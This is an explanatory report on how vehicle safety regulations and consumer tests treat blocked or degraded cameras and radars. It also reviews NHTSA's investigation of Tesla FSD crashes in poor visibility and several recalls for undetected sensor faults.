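Under Regulation 171, a car also can't activate its steering and speed assistance unless its emergency systems work. If a blocked camera disables emergency braking and the car detects this, its steering assistance shouldn't activate either.

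Testers can create artificial faults, but the regulation doesn't specify what material to block a sensor with or how much to use. For some variations of a test, the authority can accept simulations or documents instead. GlobalAutoRegs lists draft amendments from March 2026 that would change the provisions on system boundaries.

### Cars that drive themselves

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023, a later version has allowed up to 130 km/h.

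The original version requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m. The system must continuously check its own performance, and one suggested check is whether it has detected an object at its full declared range since the car started. It must also detect conditions that shorten its range and respond by slowing down, handing control to the driver or not switching on.

When a Level 3 system detects a failure, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to stop itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If the failure is severe, the car may start to stop at once.

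The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis, requires the system to diagnose its own faults, judge whether it can still drive, and reach a minimal risk condition if it can't. The EU originally limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188*, which extends approval for automated valet parking to vehicles produced in unlimited numbers.

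A global rule may soon follow. The UN forum adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

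Regulation 185 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. For a car that relies on lidar, a convincing safety case would have to cover ice on the lidar's window. A safety case could provide better evidence than a single track test, but that depends largely on how closely the authority examines it.

Guidance on applying the regulation could make reviews more consistent. China submitted a proposal on sensor failures for this guidance in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a version dated 13 November covers how a system should drive when something fails.

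### Approval before sale, or recalls afterwards

Under the UN rules, a carmaker submits documents and a representative vehicle to an approval authority before selling the model. Under Regulation 79, the authority can then inspect the maker's production checks, normally every two years. It can withdraw the approval if sample vehicles fail.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards. It can order a recall if a vehicle breaches a standard or has a safety defect, even if no standard covers that defect.

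Suppose a car's detector recognises black tape over a camera but misses frost. The car would pass a UN approval test if the testers used tape. The document review might reveal the weakness, but only if someone asked for results with frost. The weakness could remain for years after the authority approved the car.

In the United States, the same car could go on sale without any outside test. Drivers' complaints and crashes might be the first evidence that it misses frost. NHTSA could then investigate this as a possible defect, as it has done with Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility. Approval is better at catching the failures that its tests cover. The US system can respond to unexpected failures, but usually only after people have been exposed to them.

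A software update can disable a detector that passed its approval test, which makes approval less reliable. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a breach of Regulation 79 caused by such an update.

Outsiders may also be unable to check how thorough an approval was. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

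### A consumer test with foam and plastic

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, gives much more detail than the legal texts. Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025), in use since January 2026, specifies how to block the forward radar and camera in tests of motorway assistance:

| Sensor | Material | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Absorbent foam, 20 cm square and 1 cm thick | Full |
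| Single camera | Opaque, dark sheet on the outside of the windscreen | Full, or 50% to 55% of the view |
| Stereo camera | The same sheet | Full, or one of the two lenses |

In tests where the blockage begins during the drive, the sensor must go from clear to blocked within two seconds. The material must fit closely and hardly vibrate, so that the car's detector doesn't reset. Testers may double the foam's thickness if the car can still detect a stationary target through it.

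The radar signal loses about 50 dB passing through the foam twice, which would cut a 200 m range to about 11 m. The wet mud made from fine dust in the Halmstad and Volvo tests would cut the same range to 45–63 m. A radar that detects the foam could therefore still miss the mud.

The camera test is similarly limited. Its dark, sharp-edged sheet should be among the easiest obstructions to recognise, whereas soiling detectors did worst on transparent layers. A two-second blockage also doesn't test whether the car can detect frost that builds up over ten minutes. Still, the 50% test is valuable because it checks for a partial obstruction, which the blindness test in Regulation 79 doesn't require.

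ISO 23150, another voluntary document, standardises the information that cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors send to the computer that combines their data. This information includes detected objects and the sensor's own performance and health. A common format helps a carmaker combine sensors from different suppliers, but it doesn't make a sensor better at recognising dirt.

### Why the rules set no amount of dirt

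Regulators have some good reasons not to specify the amount or type of dirt a car must detect. The same patch of mud can blind one car and barely affect another with different sensors. If a rule named one material, suppliers could also tune their detectors to recognise that material and neglect others.

If a rule doesn't specify how much sensing a car can lose before it must warn, or how quickly it must detect the loss, two cars can comply with very different detectors. One might warn after losing a quarter of its range, and the other only when it can detect almost nothing. Requiring the car to warn "immediately" doesn't limit the detection time if the delay is measured from when the car detects the problem, because a detector that takes five minutes to recognise slush can still comply.

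The legal tests also don't measure how often a detector misses deposits or raises false alarms about clean sensors. The two false activation tests in FMVSS 127 check for needless braking, not needless warnings about dirt.

A test could measure braking instead of specifying an amount of dirt. Testers could cover the radar with sheets that weaken its signal in steps of 5 dB, and the camera with increasingly hazy film. At each step, they would check whether the car still stopped in time for a stationary vehicle and a pedestrian. The car would pass if its warning came on before it failed to stop, and within a set number of seconds after the testers covered the sensor.

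## When has a car failed to notice that it could not see well?

The best-documented cases come from a US investigation of Teslas that crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a driver must supervise. Recall files describe cases with other causes, including a camera whose blockage detector wasn't running and radars that carmakers set up incorrectly at the factory. Investigators did not trace a crash to frost or mud on a sensor in any of these cases.

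### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists the four crash reports that led to the investigation. In each case, a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports it to NHTSA |
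| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to its degradation detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them |

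An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. This one would end around September 2027.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The first vehicle count stopped at model year 2024 and the new one runs to 2026, so the increase doesn't show that the problem spread to older cars.

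NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, but by 2026 it had become a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A car that slowed down in fog without warning the driver might pass under the original wording but fail under the new one.

All nine crashes involve reduced visibility rather than obstruction. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility to include only conditions that the car can't clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because a car has wipers and headlights. A lens washer would not have helped in these crashes, and they are only indirect evidence of how well a Tesla detects mud.

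### Undetected, or detected too late

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes of the same kind in Tesla's answers. It says that "in each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

It is unclear whether "each" includes the original nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Sriram and Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, used the more cautious phrase "many of the crashes reviewed".

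Software can compare frames to spot a vehicle that was detected and then lost, but if the vehicle was never detected, the software has to detect the poor view from the image alone.

Glare can hide a vehicle while leaving most of the picture clear. Suppose a camera's view is 50 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. A car 60 m ahead, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, fills about 0.16% of that view. A patch of glare could cover the car while more than 99% of the picture stayed sharp, so the result of a test that averages sharpness over the whole picture would barely change. Fog affects most of the picture, but a detector that compares recent frames can miss fog that thickens gradually, just as it can miss slow-forming frost. These are possible explanations, since NHTSA hasn't published how Tesla's detector works.

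NHTSA doesn't say how many seconds "immediately before" means. The stopping distance calculated earlier for 120 km/h is 161 m, so a driver at that speed would need an alert at least 4.8 seconds before reaching a stationary vehicle. A driver alerted two seconds before impact could still slow the car, but couldn't avoid the crash by braking alone.

In its July letter, NHTSA required Tesla to break this delay into stages: how long the system takes to recognise a poor view after fog or glare first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. The answers would show whether the system is slow to detect the problem or detects it promptly but alerts the driver late. NHTSA also asked for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun.

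### Tesla's side of the case

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and estimated that its updated detector "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. The update might not have prevented those three, because an earlier alert doesn't guarantee that the driver brakes in time. Tesla didn't expect the update to affect the other six.

NHTSA is concerned that the detector fails "both as originally deployed and later updated", but in March 2026 the agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The evidence against the older version is therefore stronger. It comes from crashes, while the published case against the newer version rests largely on Tesla's estimate.

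Work on the update began one day after Tesla reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA doesn't say the report prompted the work.

In a companion document with the same title and date, which closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA notes Tesla's April 2025 claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term suggests that the software uses the pixels' raw readings instead of a processed picture, which could help in some cases.

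Suppose the raw readings run from 0 to 4,095, and normal processing turns everything above 3,000 white. A pale lorry with a reading of 3,200 would disappear against a sky at 3,600 in the processed image, although the raw readings still differ by 400. If bright sun raises both readings to 4,095, the lorry disappears from the raw data too. Using raw readings should help much less in fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

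A camera that works better in glare could also change when the driver gets a warning. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon counting. Raising them would make sense if the cameras can see through the glare, but otherwise the detector would miss cases of poor visibility.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing all FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, so the nine crashes NHTSA has identified may not be all that occurred.

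Tesla's broader defence is that the driver is in charge. A footnote on its website says that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. Fog is visible through the windscreen, so an attentive driver has a reason to take over even without an alert.

This argument is weaker for glare. A driver who lowers the sun visor may see the road well and have no way of knowing that glare keeps the camera from detecting the car ahead. NHTSA says reports of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

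NHTSA also asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to take over in fog. But NHTSA hasn't shown that any of the nine drivers had seen such statements.

### What NHTSA has asked since the upgrade

Several of NHTSA's July requests concern how Tesla balances missed detections against false alarms. The agency asked for the number of correct and incorrect results from two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many of the training and testing examples show fog, glare or dust. If few do, the detector could have high overall accuracy but still perform poorly in the conditions of these crashes.

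NHTSA also asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. It asked for a description of any trade-offs, such as more missed detections. The request doesn't show that Tesla made any such trade-offs.

NHTSA is also looking at Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message on a central screen, but a chime that sounds at every sunset may teach drivers to ignore it. NHTSA asked for any studies behind the decision, which would show whether Tesla had tested how drivers responded.

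The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had given NHTSA earlier. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but Electrek acknowledges that it doesn't know what the document contains, so the document can't yet settle the dispute over camera-only cars.

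Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA gave Tesla six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those on the crash data, photon counting, false alarms and "Radar Saves Us", according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall, closed the case or published Tesla's answers.

### The pillar camera whose detector was off

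Tesla recalled cars that could fail to detect a blocked pillar camera. Cars with its fourth-generation driver assistance computer use a neural network to detect "blindness" in each camera. From software version 2023.32.4, this network ran on the camera in the B-pillar, between the front and rear doors, only if the driver had Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on in the settings. Someone using ordinary Autosteer could therefore have a blocked pillar camera and get no warning.

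A Tesla recall covered certain Model S, X, 3 and Y cars that breached UN Regulation 79 because they neither warned the driver nor prevented a lane change. Tesla corrected the fault over the air with software version 2024.26.7. The version numbers begin with a year and a week, which suggests that the fault lasted about 46 weeks.

Testers could easily have missed the error, because covering the pillar camera while FSD was on would have triggered the correct alert. To find the error, they would have had to repeat the test with FSD off, even though the camera, tape and detector were the same.

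Tesla argues that there was no unreasonable risk if only the pillar camera was blocked, and that blindness detection still worked on all the other cameras. Other cameras overlap with the pillar camera's view, and the driving network works from video, so it can use footage from a moment earlier. For example, a car approaching from behind may appear in another camera's view before it draws level. But the approval rules required each camera to be assessed on its own, so the overlap did not count.

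The argument is plausible for a patch of mud on one camera, but Tesla gives no test results to support it. It is also less convincing if the same weather affects both sides of the car. Tesla refers to "the B-pillar camera", although the car has one on each side. If the network was off for both, road salt could have covered both cameras without any alert.

### Radars that failed without a warning

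Toyota's 2021 C-HR is the clearest case from another carmaker. The radar on some cars had not been fully set up at the factory. Their pre-collision system didn't work, and the car displayed no message or indicator, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-107*. In its notice of the same recall, the Hong Kong Transport Department explains that the radar was never activated and so couldn't detect a vehicle in front.

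Toyota found that adaptive cruise control and lane tracing could be affected too, because both need the radar to have finished its set-up. Its engineers looked for the cause with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. They established that the radar needs a constant power supply to finish its set-up, then ran bench tests to find out how it could fail to finish adjusting the direction of its beam. They first suspected low voltage.

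The recall covered 36,558 cars built between June 2020 and July 2021, but Toyota expected only 0.03% of them, about 11 cars, to have the fault, Carscoops reports. Because no warning light identified the faulty cars, dealers had to inspect the radar in every car, following the instructions in a notice from Toyota.

It isn't clear why the C-HR gave no warning. The radar may have kept sending messages on time, which would pass a check for missing data, or its fault reporting may have started only after initialisation. In either case, the car could have been designed to treat unfinished initialisation as a fault.

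Two Ford recalls concern radars that pointed in the wrong direction. Ford recalled some 2021 Broncos because the factory had misaligned the radar used for adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. The cars could follow too closely, and emergency braking "may react slowly, or not react at all", according to Justia's *FORD BRONCO 2021*. Transport Canada describes a similar fault in some 2023 Ford Escapes, which could also detect an obstacle that wasn't there and brake suddenly.

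A misaligned radar can place a distant vehicle in the wrong lane. The car may then ignore a lorry in its own lane, or brake for one in another lane that it would have passed safely.

The Ford notices describe how the cars could behave but not whether a warning appeared, so they are weaker examples of a missed detection than the C-HR. A misaligned radar can trigger a warning in other cars. Stellantis' *Auto Emergency Braking Unavailable/Service Required Message on Cluster* (2025), a bulletin for mechanics, describes a self-calibrating radar that can store a code for "Wrong Mounting Position". The driver then sees a message that emergency braking is unavailable.

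### Ice and condensation leave little evidence

The recalls above involve errors in software or factory set-up, which an engineer can reproduce months later, but ice on a radar may melt before anyone inspects the car. A carmaker can also treat a blocked radar as a known limitation instead of a defect. Kia's *Smart Cruise Control disabled*, part of an owner's manual, says that snow on the radar cover normally triggers a message, but that cruise control may not work properly even when no message appears.

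Some evidence suggests that Teslas have failed to notice blocked cameras. Tesla introduced a stricter front-camera check for Summon, which implies that the earlier check had missed some blockages. Electrek reports that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the car sometimes fails to detect it. Electrek gives no figures, so its report shows at most that the problem exists.

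### Four causes of a missed detection

| Cause | Cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector wasn't running | Tesla's pillar camera | Confirmed by Tesla |
| The detector didn't recognise the condition | Some of the FSD crashes, and possibly the misaligned Ford radars | A finding by NHTSA for FSD, but uncertain for Ford |
| The alert came too late | Other FSD crashes | A finding by NHTSA, without published times |
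| The car didn't show an alert | Toyota C-HR | Confirmed in the recall report, but not explained |

NHTSA's description of the FSD crashes uses "and/or", so nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of the nine belong in the second row and how many in the third. The Zoox robotaxis that might not have recognised heavy smoke also fit the second row, although they had no driver to warn.

The C-HR is in the last row because the missing message is the only certain part of the failure. If the radar's self-check never started, the case belongs in the first row. The Tesla camera heater that switches itself off is a clearer example of an alert not shown, because it stores a code that only service staff can see. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to count "Non-Driver Facing" alerts about poor visibility before each crash, which suggests that FSD may have similar hidden alerts.

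Each cause needs a different remedy. If the detector isn't running, a stored record of whether each test has run could reveal the gap, and the car could keep Autosteer off until every required test has returned a result. If the detector runs but doesn't recognise dust, it needs better training data or a second kind of sensor. If the alert comes too late, the detector may need a lower threshold or a shorter waiting time, though either change would also cause more false alarms. If the software finds the problem but doesn't alert the driver, adding a message on the screen may be enough.

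The table also has no row for cases where an alert appears in time but the driver doesn't notice it. Tesla's silent yellow message could cause such failures, which would look like successes in a record of what the software displayed.

### What crash reports can't show

US carmakers must report any crash that injured or killed someone or led to a tow if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of these reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's systems probably also cover more miles than any other carmaker's, so the total doesn't show that they crash more often per mile.

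In nearly all its reports, Tesla redacts the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Readers therefore can't tell whether there was fog, whether an alert appeared or whether the car had the updated detector. Lambert says GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

The public can still see the city, month, time, type of road, vehicle and speed before the crash. Lambert matches these details to local news and police accounts. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more matches from November 2026. A match can show that Autopilot or FSD was on during a particular crash, but not what the car's cameras could see.

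Much of this information is likely to remain secret. The Washington Post sued to obtain Tesla's vehicle safety records, but in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the company's crash descriptions and its hardware and software versions are confidential because disclosing them would harm Tesla competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge wasn't convinced that releasing the operating-area data would.

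In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep marked material from its answers in the visibility investigation private "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own cars and that others could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version.

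In December 2025, NHTSA also asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents, as Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows. In March 2026, it asked for data on eight, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The two groups may overlap with each other or with the nine crashes, so adding them up could count some incidents more than once.

Crash reports can also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. A count of recent crashes may therefore be too low.

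Even complete reports wouldn't show how often a detector fails. They leave out drives when the detector missed fog but nothing was in the way, and drives when it gave a timely warning and the driver took over. If a detector missed 1,000 foggy stretches of road and nine ended in a crash, the reports would include only those nine. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, but estimating the risk in fog would require the miles driven in fog. To measure missed detections, someone would have to check a sample of ordinary drives against an independent record of what the cameras could see.
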